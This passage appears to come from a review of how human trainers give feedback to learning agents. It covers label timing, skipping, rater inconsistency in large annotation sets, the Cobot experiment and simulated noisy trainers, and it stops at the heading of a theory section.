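The difference in accuracy may be mostly due to timing. The best action in Mountain Car usually stays the same for many steps, so advice that arrives a step late is usually still right. A late judgement is more likely to be wrong, because an untrained agent may have switched to another action by then. The researchers had also explained the best strategy to everyone in advance. They assigned students to the two groups, so the results don't show which method people would have chosen. Both groups were about equally happy with the time they had spent.

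In *Newtonian Action Advice*, Krening (2018) had 24 people who weren't experts in machine learning train two agents by voice in a rescue game. One agent learned from praise and criticism, and the other from directions such as "left". People found the agent that took directions less frustrating, clearer and more intelligent, and they finished training it sooner. But they gave both agents about the same amount of input, so people don't always say more when they can give advice.

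The two agents also differed in how visibly they responded. The agent that took directions obeyed at once and kept going the same way for several steps, whereas the agent that took praise and criticism changed only its later choices. Krening reports that people became more frustrated if an agent followed advice only some of the time. People may therefore care more about seeing their input have an effect than about what type of input they give.

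Advice also requires the trainer to know what the agent should do. In White and colleagues' user study, six people taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip by judging short clips. They could recognise a good backflip, but few people could say how each joint should move at each moment. Evaluative feedback and preference labels are still useful for tasks like this, even if people would rather give instructions.

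### Time and effort per label

White and colleagues also compared how quickly people gave ratings and preference labels. Twenty people each spent 30 minutes labelling single clips as good or bad and another 30 minutes choosing the better of two clips, in random order. They gave 14.03 ratings a minute but 8.7 preferences, or one label every 4.3 and 6.9 seconds respectively. Preferences took longer partly because people had to watch two clips, each lasting one to two seconds. In a task with a simulated cheetah, where the two clips often looked very similar, a preference took more than twice as long as a rating.

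Speed is only an advantage if the labels are accurate enough. If both answers are equally common, a label with flip rate e carries at most

1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits of information. With a flip rate of 14%, this is 0.42 bits, so 14.03 ratings would provide about 5.8 bits a minute. To match that, preferences at 8.7 a minute would need a flip rate of about 6% or less. White and colleagues did not measure flip rates, and the 14% comes from a different task, so it remains unclear which type of label gives more information per minute.

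In questionnaires, people said comparing clips was more demanding, difficult and discouraging than rating them, but they liked the two methods equally. One person preferred comparisons because they were more challenging. A high workload score is therefore not enough to predict that people will refuse to answer.

Time pressure has clearer effects. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), Xu, Agarwal and colleagues had online workers press one key for a program's correct moves in a maze and another for its wrong moves. The time between moves varied. The last two columns of the table leave out people who labelled fewer than half the moves.

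| Time between moves | Comfort, out of 7 | People who labelled under half the moves | Correct moves identified | Wrong moves identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | 5.4 | 25% | 74.1% | 53.4% |
| 1 second | 4.9 | 31% | 69.8% | 52.6% |
| 0.5 seconds | 3.9 | 43% | 56.4% | 21.6% |

These percentages probably count unlabelled moves as failures, so they can't be converted into flip rates. Some of the errors at the fastest speed may be late responses. At the slowest speed, people took an average of 0.54 seconds to respond to a wrong move. At the fastest speed, moves were half a second apart, so such a response would arrive just after the next move. The average recorded response time at the fastest speed was only 0.2 seconds, which suggests that many presses were late reactions to the previous move.

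Xu and colleagues ran this test to argue for reading people's reactions from their brain activity, so they had an interest in finding key presses inadequate. Still, a quarter of the workers labelled fewer than half the moves even at the slowest speed. Most workers said they would need between 1.5 and 3 seconds, or longer, to label every move correctly, so some labels may be missing because workers lacked time rather than willingness.

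### Skipping and forced answers

Sometimes people have time to answer but don't know what to say. Several users of Guillory and Bilmes's film site wanted to be able to answer "Maybe". This option would cause a problem in a system that assumes error-free answers, because the program chooses the question whose least helpful answer would make the most progress. If users can always answer "Maybe" and that answer fits every film, the least helpful answer to any question rules out nothing, so no question seems worth asking. A program that allows for noise can treat "Maybe" as one more imperfect answer.

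Preference labels have a similar problem. White and colleagues point out that many methods require a strict choice, even between clips of similar quality. Other methods let people call two clips equally good, but people still can't say that both are bad.

None of these studies compared forced and optional answers, but a made-up example illustrates the difference. Suppose a person compares 1,000 pairs of clips, each pairing a clip from agent A with one from agent B. In 700 pairs the person sees a difference and chooses A's clip 95% of the time. In the other 300 the person can't tell which is better. The last column gives the difference between the agents' scores that best fits the labels under a Bradley-Terry model with each agent as a single option.

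| What happens with the 300 unclear pairs | Share of labels for A | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| The person skips them | 95% | 2.9 |
| The person guesses at random | 81.5% | 1.5 |
| "Can't tell" counts as half a vote for each agent | 81.5% | 1.5 |
| The person picks the clip with more movement, which is always B's | 66.5% | 0.7 |

When people skip unclear cases, A's lead looks about twice as large as when they guess, because only the clear cases remain. Counting "can't tell" as half a vote for each option gives the same average result as guessing, without the added randomness. Forcing a choice works worst when people fall back on an irrelevant habit, which hides much of A's lead.

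The right figure depends on why the person couldn't tell. If the clips in the unclear pairs were equally good, a difference of 1.5 is a fair summary. If A's clips were better in a way that was hard to see, 1.5 is too low. A researcher who has recorded the "can't tell" answers can show those 300 pairs again, more slowly or to someone else. If the person had been forced to choose, the researcher couldn't identify which 300 of the 1,000 labels were guesses.

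## Records from a deployed agent and from large annotation projects

Most laboratory sessions with trainers last less than an hour, but records from a deployed agent or a large annotation project can cover weeks or months.

### Five months with Cobot

LambdaMOO is a text-based virtual world, founded in 1990, where people type to talk, move between rooms and perform actions such as hugging. Cobot was a software character there, usually found in a busy public room called the Living Room. From 10 May to 10 October 2000, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues let users train Cobot by reward and punishment, an experiment they reported in *Cobot* (2001). *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) gives a fuller account.

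Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, bring up sport or politics in one of four ways, start one of two versions of a word game called a roll call, comment on the mood of the room, or introduce two people. Users could type "reward" or "punish", and playful commands such as "hug" and "spank" counted as weaker versions of these. The program credited all feedback to the latest action it had chosen. It learned a separate policy for each user and mixed the policies of whoever was present, so a few keen trainers could not decide everything.

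Cobot took 63,123 of these actions, and about 5% of them (3,171) received feedback. Of the 254 people who gave feedback, 218 did so 20 times or fewer and 15 did so at least 50 times. One person, whom the researchers call User M, gave feedback on 594 actions, nearly a fifth of those that received any. A single reward model for the whole community would have reflected User M's taste far more than a typical user's.

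The average reward per action and the average amount of feedback of either kind both fell over the five months. These were running averages over the whole period, so the latest feedback must have been even scarcer than the averages. Cobot had still learned what its most active trainers wanted, although in most reinforcement learning falling reward means that the agent is getting worse. Its policy for User M chose roll calls with probability 0.99. Its policy for User S, who gave feedback 69 times, chose comments on the room with probability 0.38, compared with 0.11 for a random choice. Both users still gave less feedback as time went on.

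Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations. Satisfied users may see no need to keep rewarding an agent that already does what they like, and bored users may become irritated by an action that once amused them. The records of M and S fit the first explanation. The second rests mainly on the researchers' experience of LambdaMOO, where people valued novelty. M and S may also have visited the Living Room less often, which would lower their feedback per action even if their opinions hadn't changed.

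The two papers warn that individual users may contradict themselves, but do not measure how often this happened. Some apparent contradictions had good reasons. One user seemed to dislike roll calls mainly when Cobot kept repeating them, and another had different preferences when alone with Cobot in its own room. A single action could also produce very different remarks. For example, Cobot treated all sentences from the politics section of the *Boston Globe* as the same action, so a user who rewarded one and punished the next may have been consistent. Users also sometimes rewarded Cobot for replying to them, and it attributed the reward to its last unprompted action.

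For most users, Cobot learned to choose all nine actions about equally often. These users may have given too little feedback to reveal a preference, or they may not have had one.

### Similar messages, different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two much larger data sets. In PRISM, ordinary users scored chatbots' answers to their own messages. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were on a scale from 0 to 100. For each person, a program found pairs of similar messages, and the researchers counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points.

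| Data set | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Median person's share of inconsistent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (20%) | 56% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (36%) | 37% |

The two percentages for PRISM are hard to reconcile, though they could both be right if a few very consistent people supplied most of the pairs. The median probably comes from a larger set reported in an appendix, where 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (55%) were inconsistent at the same similarity threshold. The average difference that Ghafouri and colleagues report for PRISM, 23.7 points, also fits the larger set better. If only 136 of 683 pairs were at least 15 points apart, those 136 would have to differ by nearly 60 points on average to produce that average, but the 44 that the researchers examined most closely differed by 35.

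The larger count doesn't measure self-contradiction either. The program compared users' messages, but the scores were for the chatbots' answers. PRISM's users saw several answers to a message side by side and scored them to show which were better. Even among the 136 pairs, 135 had identical messages but only 65 had identical answers. In the larger set, the share of inconsistent pairs stays between 54% and 55% whether the messages are loosely similar or identical. This suggests most of the variation in scores comes from differences between the answers.

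The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. All 673 comparisons come from seven pairs of requests. In three pairs, the two requests asked for much the same thing in different words. In the other four, one request was worse, for example because it asked for a more graphic description of cruelty to an animal. People scored the worse request more than 15 points higher in 106 of the 392 comparisons from these four pairs. The 240 includes these 106 comparisons, even though the researchers expected a careful rater to score the worse request higher.

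The three equivalent pairs are better evidence. The scores differed by more than 15 points in 82 of the 281 comparisons (29%), and by more than 30 in 47 (17%). One person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Some of these differences may still be reasonable responses to wording. On average, people rated one reactor request 15 points more harmful than the other, so they may have seen a difference that the researcher who judged the pair equivalent did not.

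A user's scores can also change while their preference between two answers stays the same. If a user scores two answers 50 and 40 on Monday and 100 and 90 on Friday, each score has risen by 50 points, but the first answer still wins. A reward model trained on these choices would receive the same label twice. To estimate how often chatbot users' preferences flip, researchers would need to show them the same two answers again and record which one they chose.

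### No preference or an unstable one

In 44 of PRISM's 136 inconsistent pairs, the same person scored the same answer from the same model to the same message. For example, one person typed "Hello", received "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and scored that reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

Ghafouri and colleagues selected these 44 pairs because the scores were at least 15 points apart. The pairs show how large a contradiction can be, but not how common contradictions are, because the researchers do not report how many exact repeats received similar scores. One person can also account for several pairs, as the scores 10, 50 and 100 make three.

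The researchers sorted the 44 pairs by probable cause. They attributed 25 to having no preference, 14 to an unstable preference, four to careless reading or confusion about the task, and one to a real but unsettled opinion. They call an unstable preference "constructed" because the person forms it on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. For example, one user asked whether Kanye West was a good role model and scored the same neutral answer 87 the first time and 54 the second. The user may have seen the answer as balanced at first and evasive later. Ghafouri and colleagues could think of no such reasons for the three scores given to the greeting.

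Whether a person has an unstable preference or none at all affects what a reward model can learn. If someone with an unstable preference chooses answer A over answer B in 75% of situations, the Bradley-Terry model can represent this as a score difference of about 1.1, a weak but real preference. Clearer instructions, such as whether to value balance over a direct answer, should make these choices more stable. Someone with no preference will choose each answer about half the time, unless an irrelevant habit sways them, such as picking whichever answer comes first. A "can't tell" option would help that person more than clearer instructions.

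Repeated scores alone cannot separate the two cases, since both produce contradictions, so Ghafouri and colleagues relied largely on the content. They attributed every contradiction about greetings and other generic remarks to a lack of preference, because they could see no basis for a preference. They report that content strongly predicts the type of contradiction, but much of that link follows from how they sorted the pairs. They acknowledge that other researchers might sort some cases differently.

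A simpler explanation for the greeting may be that the user scored it against the other answers on the screen, which could have been better or worse each time. A score of 50, the middle of the scale, also appears in several of the published examples, and people may have used it to skip a question. Scores alone cannot distinguish these possibilities from having no preference.

### Does removing inconsistent raters help?

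Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the least consistent raters from PluriHarms reverses the majority's judgement of harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of raters scored requests 13 points higher on average than the other half. If inconsistency were only random error, the more consistent raters should not be so much stricter.

However, this measure of consistency uses the variance of each person's scores on a topic, not repeated ratings. It divides that variance by the variance expected for the same number of the person's scores chosen at random. A ratio near 0 counts as consistent and a ratio near 1 as no better than random.

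Suppose two people rate five requests about child safety, ranging from a parent's innocent question to a request for help with abuse. One scores them 90, 95, 95, 95 and 100, and the other 5, 20, 60, 90 and 100. The variances are 10 and 1,400. If random sets of either person's scores have a variance of 1,400, the ratios of the first variance to the second are about 0.01 for one person and 1 for the other. The second person looks inconsistent because they distinguished between the requests, although both people might give the same scores if they rated the requests again tomorrow. Filtering by this ratio may therefore remove people who judge each request on its details and keep people who disapprove of the whole topic. That would also explain why the remaining raters are stricter.

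The figure of 18.6% is also doubtful. The researchers calculated it by repeatedly drawing five raters and taking a majority vote. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the raters, instead of from all of them, reversed the result for 17 of the 150 requests in PluriHarms, or 11%. Drawing only from the less consistent half reversed it for 11 requests. Together, these reversals equal 18.7% of the requests, so the published figure may count both comparisons.

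Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or down-weighting raters would produce a better reward model. A changed majority may not be more accurate, and there is no outside standard for how harmful these requests are. The ratios varied smoothly from person to person, without a separate group of bad raters, so a designer who wanted to exclude inconsistent people would have no obvious cutoff. Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted the ratios.

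### Longer runs of the same label

Timed records can show whether labelling changes over a project. For *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues had three students, all native speakers, label 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, over about ten weeks. After a short training round, the students labelled seven batches of about 500 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate.

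Agreement between the students, corrected for chance, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. With five labels, this means two students gave the same label to about 94% of tweets at first and 68% at the end. Most disagreements were about whether a tweet was negative or neutral.

The students' runs of identical labels also grew longer, from an average of 1.4 or 1.5 tweets in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, though the trend was weak for one student. Abdulmumin and colleagues see this as a sign that two of the students had started labelling automatically.

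Run length also depends on the mix of tweets. If tweets arrive in random order and a share pᵢ of them deserves label i, a perfectly careful person produces an average run of

1 / (1 − Σpᵢ²)

In the final data set, about 15% of tweets are positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, so labels in random order would have an average run of 1.6. If a batch were 60% neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive, the average would be 1.9. The increase the researchers found could therefore come from a batch with more neutral tweets. Comparing each student's runs with those in a shuffled copy of the same labels would show whether the order had changed as well as the mix. Even then, a student who had honestly adopted a broader idea of "neutral" would use that label more often and produce longer runs.

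The students' speed was a poor indicator of their care. The median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds in training to less than nine by the sixth batch, but the students sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement remained high. They spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on the others.

Agreement was much more closely related to how far apart in time the students had labelled a tweet.

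| Time between the first and last label | Tweets | Agreement above chance | Pairs of labels that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than a minute | 901 | 0.98 | 98% |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 | 84% |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 | 84% |
| More than a day | 2,148 | 0.65 | 72% |

If each student had a fixed standard and worked independently, these gaps should make no difference. The students' standards may have drifted separately. Alternatively, students who worked at the same time may have influenced each other, or shared a passing state of mind that gave them the same errors. They could not see each other's labels in the software, but three people who label the same tweet within a minute may well be sitting together, and the researchers do not report whether they talked.

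The gaps also grew during the project, from an average of less than a day in the first two batches to more than 20 days in the last, when the students were preparing for the end of the semester. Tiredness, exam pressure and separate working hours all increased together, so it is unclear from the record which of them lowered agreement. Comparing short and long gaps within the same batch would help. Having each student label some tweets twice would have helped more, because it would show whether each student's labelling had changed or the students had only come to differ from one another.

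### Hidden repeats

In a study from October 2026, *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues investigated the growing use of "rather than" in research papers, which many readers associate with text written by language models. Two of the researchers labeled 1,000 sentences containing the phrase as annoying, legitimate or unsure. In each of two batches, the software showed each annotator 40 early sentences again later without marking them as repeats.

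Annotator A1 gave the same label to 61 of the 80 repeats (76%), and A2 to 67 (84%). These rates are close to the 76% self-agreement of crowdworkers who labelled robot clips good or bad in the laboratory. But most sentences were legitimate, which makes repeating a label easy. A1 found about 9% of sentences annoying, so perhaps seven of the 80 had that label the first time, and A1 changed it on four of them the second time. A1 was therefore much less consistent on the sentences that mattered most to the study than on the repeats overall.

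The annotators did not become steadily more or less easily annoyed within a batch. The share of sentences A1 found annoying rose early on and then stayed level, while A2's share was flat within each batch. Some image annotators, by contrast, became less accurate during a single session. The shares changed more between sessions on different days, as can be seen in each annotator's results for sentences from 2026 papers.

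| Annotator | First batch | Second batch | Later session with new sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 11.5% | 11.6% | 17.9% |
| A2 | 5.6% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

Some of these differences could be due to chance. A1 reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase; if so, A1's judgments drifted without A1 becoming less careful. Both annotators were experienced researchers who had helped to design the study and expected recent papers to annoy them more. Their results are weak evidence of how consistent a non-expert would be, but they show that people's judgments can change between sessions while seeming steady within each one.

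### Agreement and shared bias

The two annotators gave the same label to 73.6% of the sentences, but they would have agreed on about 68% by chance, given how often each of them used each label. A1 found 91 sentences annoying and A2 found 66, but only 19 annoyed both. Raw agreement rates for preference labels should also be compared with chance agreement, especially if one answer is usually much better or people tend to choose the longer one.

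High agreement can also come from a bias that raters share. Zamaraeva and colleagues examined four public sets of preference labels for language models, two from people and two from other models. The raters favoured answers that contained "rather than", as did publicly available reward models. Yet about half of the 2026 papers contained at least one use of the phrase that annoyed A1, and slightly fewer contained one that annoyed A2.

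Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that comparing two answers at a time causes this. A phrase that makes one answer sound careful becomes tiresome when repeated, but a rater who sees only two answers is unlikely to notice the repetition. If so, the reward model would learn to favor phrasing that readers dislike, even if the raters agreed closely. But the annotators and the preference raters were different people and judged different kinds of text. Showing the same people both single comparisons and longer documents would test the idea more directly.

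### What a few repeats can tell a designer

Asking annotators to label some items again adds little to a project's cost. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person and at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, repeating 5% of items adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

Twenty repeats are enough for a rough check of each person. Someone whose true self-agreement is 76% will usually score between about 55% and 95%, so the check will identify some people who answer at random but miss most gradual drift. Pooling repeats from many people gives a more precise average, but it can hide changes in individuals when one person becomes stricter and another more lenient.

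It is harder to have someone judge the same behavior twice when they are training an agent live. A tweet is the same in March and May, but Cobot could not recreate a conversation in the Living Room, and its users knew what it had done since. A designer could show users a recording, but they would be judging an action that their feedback could no longer change. Text annotators also don't watch an agent improve, so we can't use their records to measure how much a live trainer's standards would rise with the agent's skill.

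## Simulated trainers and how closely they resemble people

A simulated trainer can judge the same behaviour as often as a researcher likes, and the researcher knows the true standard behind its judgements. It also saves many hours of human labour. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gave an agent learning to use a simulated hammer up to 80,000 preference labels per run, and repeated each run ten times. At the 8.7 labels a minute that White and colleagues measured, a person would need about 153 hours to give 80,000 labels.

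*Modeling Variation in Human Feedback with User Inputs* (Huang, Aronson and Short, 2024) reviewed 18 papers on robots that learn from feedback. Thirteen came from three robotics conferences held between 2020 and 2022, and the other five introduced well-known methods such as TAMER and COACH. Ten papers used both people and simulated trainers, three only simulated trainers, and five only people. Most of the simulated trainers were oracles, although one paper added a second trainer that was wrong 32.7% of the time. Eleven of the 18 papers acknowledged that people behave differently from oracles, but each discussed only one or two differences.

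### Five ways to vary an oracle

Huang and colleagues start with an oracle that rewards the best action and punishes any other, then vary five properties of its feedback. Their formulas also let researchers measure the same properties in people. Each of the robot's actions counts as rewarded, punished or neither, depending on the majority of presses between its start and one second after its end.

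- Frequency = (rewarded + punished) / N.
- Delay is the average time from the start of the latest action to the press.
- Accuracy = correct / N. Feedback is correct if it rewards the best action or punishes any other.
- Bias = ½ + ½ × (rewarded − best) / N, where "best" is the number of times the robot took the best action. Values above ½ indicate a positive bias.
- Strictness = ½ × (mean rank of rewarded actions + mean of 1 − rank for punished actions). Ranks run from 0 for the worst available action to 1 for the best.

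For example, a robot takes ten actions, four of which are the best available. The trainer rewards those four and two others, punishes two and ignores two. Frequency is 0.8, and accuracy and bias are both 0.6. Silence counts as an error in the accuracy score, so a trainer who responds to half the actions cannot score above 0.5 for accuracy.

The published strictness formula measures how well a trainer separates good actions from bad ones, not how strict the trainer is. Suppose a robot has five options and takes each equally often. A trainer who rewards only the best option scores ½ × (1 + 0.625), or 0.81, and a trainer who punishes only the worst gets the same score, from ½ × (0.625 + 1). Random feedback scores about 0.5.

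Huang and colleagues tested the five properties on a small game in which a taxi picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. The agent learned from both the game's reward and a simulated trainer for 2,000 episodes. They defined a less strict trainer as one that rewarded lower-ranked actions, so the problem with the formula does not affect the results.

Infrequent feedback, long delays and low accuracy all slowed learning. Leniency could prevent it altogether, probably because a trainer who rewards nearly everything does little to distinguish the best action from the others. Bias had little effect unless the trainer never punished, although it made more difference in the first 250 episodes. Huang and colleagues suspect that the game was small enough, and training long enough, for the agent to recover. Few people would train an agent for 2,000 episodes, so the early difference may matter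 more in practice.

Despite this result, positive bias in people may still be harmful. The biased simulated trainer skipped some punishments but never rewarded an action that didn't deserve it. Real trainers skip punishments and also give undeserved rewards, which in this model are a form of leniency, the most damaging fault.

### Feedback that arrives late or stops

Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, concentrated on timing. Their simulated trainer watched an agent in a maze, rewarded moves that brought it closer to the goal and punished the rest. In the tests with delay, feedback came at once 30% of the time, one move late 60% and two moves late 10%. The agents assumed that all three delays were equally likely. The researchers also varied how often the trainer gave feedback, and in some tests feedback stopped permanently after 30 episodes.

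One agent learned only from the maze's own reward, a second added the feedback to that reward, and a third, Deep TAMER, learned only from feedback. The researchers' own agent, DQN-TAMER, learns a function Q from the maze's reward and a separate function H from feedback. It takes the action with the highest value of

α_q Q(s, a) + α_h H(s, a)

The weight α_h shrinks by 0.01% at every step, so the trainer's influence halves about every 6,900 steps.

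The agent that added feedback to its reward did better than the one that ignored the trainer only when feedback arrived without delay. Less frequent feedback particularly harmed Deep TAMER, which also stopped improving once the trainer stopped. DQN-TAMER kept improving because it still had the maze's reward, but many designers use human feedback because they have no such reward.

Arakawa and colleagues also built a robot car that read a person's facial expressions as feedback. The software mistook good feedback for bad, or bad for good, about 15% of the time, but the car still learned its way through a maze. This was a demonstration, and they did not compare results at other error rates.

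The simulated trainer differed from a person in ways the researchers did not intend. It ignored walls when it measured distance, so it would punish the agent for taking a necessary detour. It also stopped after 30 episodes however well the agent was doing, whereas most of Knox and Stone's Tetris trainers decided when to stop based on the agent's progress.

### Measuring the five properties in people

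Huang and colleagues also measured their five properties in 22 people, nearly all with little or no experience with robots. Participants watched recordings of a robot arm trying to lower a cup over a small ball-shaped robot, and pressed one button for good actions and another for bad ones. About half did not respond to every action, and nobody responded instantly.

About 90% of participants leaned slightly towards reward. Part of this may come from the bias formula, which assumes only the best action deserves a reward. If the arm has to move both forward and left, a person may reasonably accept either order. Huang and colleagues also describe the participants as more lenient than an oracle, because most had strictness values between 50% and 70%. Given how the formula works, those values may only mean that people sometimes confused good actions with bad ones.

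Participants then adjusted sliders until a simulated trainer behaved as they thought they had. Only their settings for bias correlated significantly with their actual feedback (correlation 0.63, p = 0.002). The correlations for accuracy (0.33), delay (−0.15) and strictness (−0.01) were not significant. With 22 participants, a correlation had to exceed about 0.42 to be significant, so people may still have some sense of their own accuracy. The researchers left frequency out of this comparison because its slider could not go below one response per action. Eight participants set accuracy to at least 99%, and seven set the delay to a hundredth of a second or less. Designers who want a realistic simulated trainer should therefore measure people's feedback instead of asking people to describe it.

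### Faults in preference labels

For preference labels, researchers usually take their simulated faults from *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021). The starting point is again an oracle, which always picks the clip with the higher total reward. In the table, R_A and R_B are the total rewards of clips A and B, r_t is the reward at step t of a clip with H steps, and σ is the function from the Bradley-Terry model.

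| Fault | Rule | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | picks A with probability σ(β(R_A − R_B)) | β = 1 |
| Short-sightedness | compares totals of γ^(H − t) × r_t | γ = 0.9 |
| Mistakes | reverses the oracle's label with probability ε | ε = 0.1 |
| Skipping | gives no label if R_A and R_B are both below δ | δ = 10% of the agent's current average reward over H steps |
| Ties | gives each clip half a vote if R_A and R_B differ by less than δ | same δ |

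The random chooser picks the worse clip 27% of the time when the clips' totals differ by 1, but less than 1% of the time when they differ by 5. The mistaken trainer is as likely to get an obvious pair wrong as a close one. The short-sighted trainer puts about 65% of the weight on the last ten steps of a 50-step clip.

Lee and colleagues found that agents often did badly with random choice and mistakes, the two faults that produce wrong labels at random. Skipping and ties did little harm, and on a difficult task with a four-legged robot they gave better results than the oracle. Cheng and colleagues later published figures for PEBBLE, one of the learning methods Lee and colleagues had tested. The walking tasks are scored out of 1,000, and the other two columns give success rates.

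| Simulated trainer | Two-legged walking | Four-legged walking | Pressing a button | Hammering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 877 | 620 | 100% | 37% |
| Ties | 931 | 743 | 100% | 53% |
| Skipping | 904 | 776 | 100% | 55% |
| Short-sightedness | 763 | 623 | 99.8% | 48% |
| 10% mistakes | 749 | – | 93% | – |
| 30% mistakes | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |

The apparent benefits of ties and skipping may be due to chance, because results varied widely between runs, especially for hammering. The losses at a 30% error rate are much larger, even though Cheng and colleagues provided two to four times as many labels as at low error rates.

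Skipping is also an unusually helpful fault in this simulation, because the trainer skips a pair only when both clips are poor. The remaining labels are correct and mostly informative. A bored person might skip any pair, including the ones the agent would learn most from.

### How much newer methods lose

In *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz reversed some of the labels in existing sets of human preferences. The agents learned only from recorded behaviour. The table averages the published scores over six tasks for three methods: Preference Transformer, which fits a Bradley-Terry reward model; DPPO, which learns a policy without a reward model; and the researchers' own method, SARA, which rewards behaviour for resembling the preferred clips as a group.

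| Labels reversed | Preference Transformer | DPPO | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.8 | 69.5 | 77.8 |
| 10% | 77.0 | 68.2 | 78.0 |
| 20% | 67.0 | 55.3 | 77.7 |
| 40% | 61.2 | 51.7 | 70.7 |

The first row may include errors made by the original labellers. There were also large swings on individual tasks that can't be seen in the averages. On one task, DPPO's score fell from 108 to 29 with 20% of labels reversed but was 55 with 40% reversed, so some of the first drop was probably due to chance.

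These losses are far smaller than PEBBLE's, but an agent can score well even when label errors have damaged its reward model. In one walking task, reversing 20% of labels reduced the correlation between Preference Transformer's learned reward and the coded reward from 0.50 to 0.11, but the agent's score fell only from 109.7 to 109.4. The recordings for this task included expert walking, so the agent could probably do well by staying close to them. A designer who looked only at the score would conclude that the errors were harmless, and might then use the same reward model where there was no expert to imitate.

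Reward models for language models can also tolerate many random errors. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports results from training with some labels made random. On RewardBench, which checks how often a model gives the better answer the higher score, accuracy was 80.4% with 25% random labels, 75.7% with 50% and 53.2% when every label was random. A random label is right about half the time, so with 50% random labels, about 25% of labels were wrong. Systematic calibration errors made no meaningful difference, but RewardBench accuracy doesn't measure whether the gap between the scores is the right size.

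Errors may do more harm if they depend on what the clips contain. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) made mistakes more likely for similar clips, clips with large differences in joint forces, or pairs for which the reward model's predictions were uncertain. At overall error rates of 10% to 40%, some of these patterns significantly reduced the performance of a method designed to filter out random mistakes. Methods without a filter did better in most settings.

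Some of these rules exaggerate human error. Li and colleagues give an example in which the probability of a reversed label is min(1, 1/d²), where d is the distance between two clips. When d is below 1, the simulated trainer is always wrong. A person who couldn't tell the clips apart would guess, and would be right half the time.

### Comparing labels from people and programs

A few researchers have trained agents on both human and simulated labels for the same task. Christiano and colleagues found that on most of their Atari games, contractors' labels worked as well as an oracle's or slightly worse. A set of contractors' labels was often about as useful as a set of oracle labels 40% smaller. Random flips at a rate of about 8% would account for that whole loss, according to the earlier formula for the information in a label. But the researchers also attribute the loss to disagreement between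 contractors and to their uneven pace, which concentrated labels on a few parts of the game.

*MENTOR* (2024) found that human labels differed from a program's labels in 10% to 20% of cases, and that agents learned at similar rates from both. It concludes that simulated labels could replace human ones in its other experiments. This substitution may be reasonable for tasks with an obvious goal, such as pushing an object to a target.

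The gap was much larger when Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no knowledge of robotics to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips. The students' labels contradicted an expert-written reward nearly 40% of the time. If all these contradictions were random mistakes, each label would carry about 0.03 bits of information, or about 3 bits for all 100 labels. Yet an agent trained on these labels with Cheng and colleagues' method learned to do several backflips in a row.

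The students were probably judging by a somewhat different standard from the coded reward. If they flipped 14% of their answers, as in the repeat-rating experiment, their standard would have to differ from the coded reward on about 36% of pairs to produce 40% disagreement. The program also chose pairs on which its reward models disagreed, and these may have been harder to judge than average. A simulated trainer with a 40% flip rate would therefore be a poor substitute for these students, although it would contradict the coded reward equally often.

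### Trainers who never change

Most of these simulated trainers make errors independently and at a constant rate throughout training. For example, two trainers might each give 1,000 labels and get 10% wrong. One makes mistakes at random throughout, while the other labels the first 800 perfectly, then gets tired and guesses on the last 200. If the agent improves during training, the second trainer provides no information about the good behaviour the agent produces at the end. A benchmark with a constant 10% error rate tests only the first case.

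Combining several faults does not solve this problem. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) simulated 30 users with different preferences. They drew one of B-Pref's five faults at random for every label, which changed 16% or 28% of labels overall. A simulated user could be short-sighted on one clip and careless on the next, but had no lasting habits and never got tired. Kim and colleagues leave tests with real people to future work.

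One element of B-Pref, the threshold δ, rises with the agent's average reward, so a clip good enough to be labelled early in training may be too poor to be labelled later. This resembles policy-dependent feedback, but Lee and colleagues introduced it because rewards have different scales in different tasks. The threshold affects only which pairs the trainer skips or calls equal, and never makes the trainer prefer a different clip.

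One of Huang and colleagues' participants described a much larger change. This person at first tolerated the robot's failed attempts to catch the ball, to let it explore, and gave more negative feedback once it had improved. The five-property model would average the two phases and represent this person as moderately strict throughout, which fits neither phase.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they modelled differences between people but not changes within a person. Their ten trials used only five recordings, so at least half of the trials repeated an earlier recording. Comparing each person's feedback across the repeats would show how much it changed during the session, and a simulated trainer's feedback could then change by the same amount.

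## Theory: what inconsistent feedback does to a learned reward

Simulations can measure how much a trainer's mistakes worsen an agent's performance, and a few lines of algebra often explain the effect. The algebra is simplest if we assume an unlimited number of labels for every pair of behaviours. Any error left in the learned scores then comes from a wrong assumption about the trainer, and more labels would not remove it.

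### Random flips

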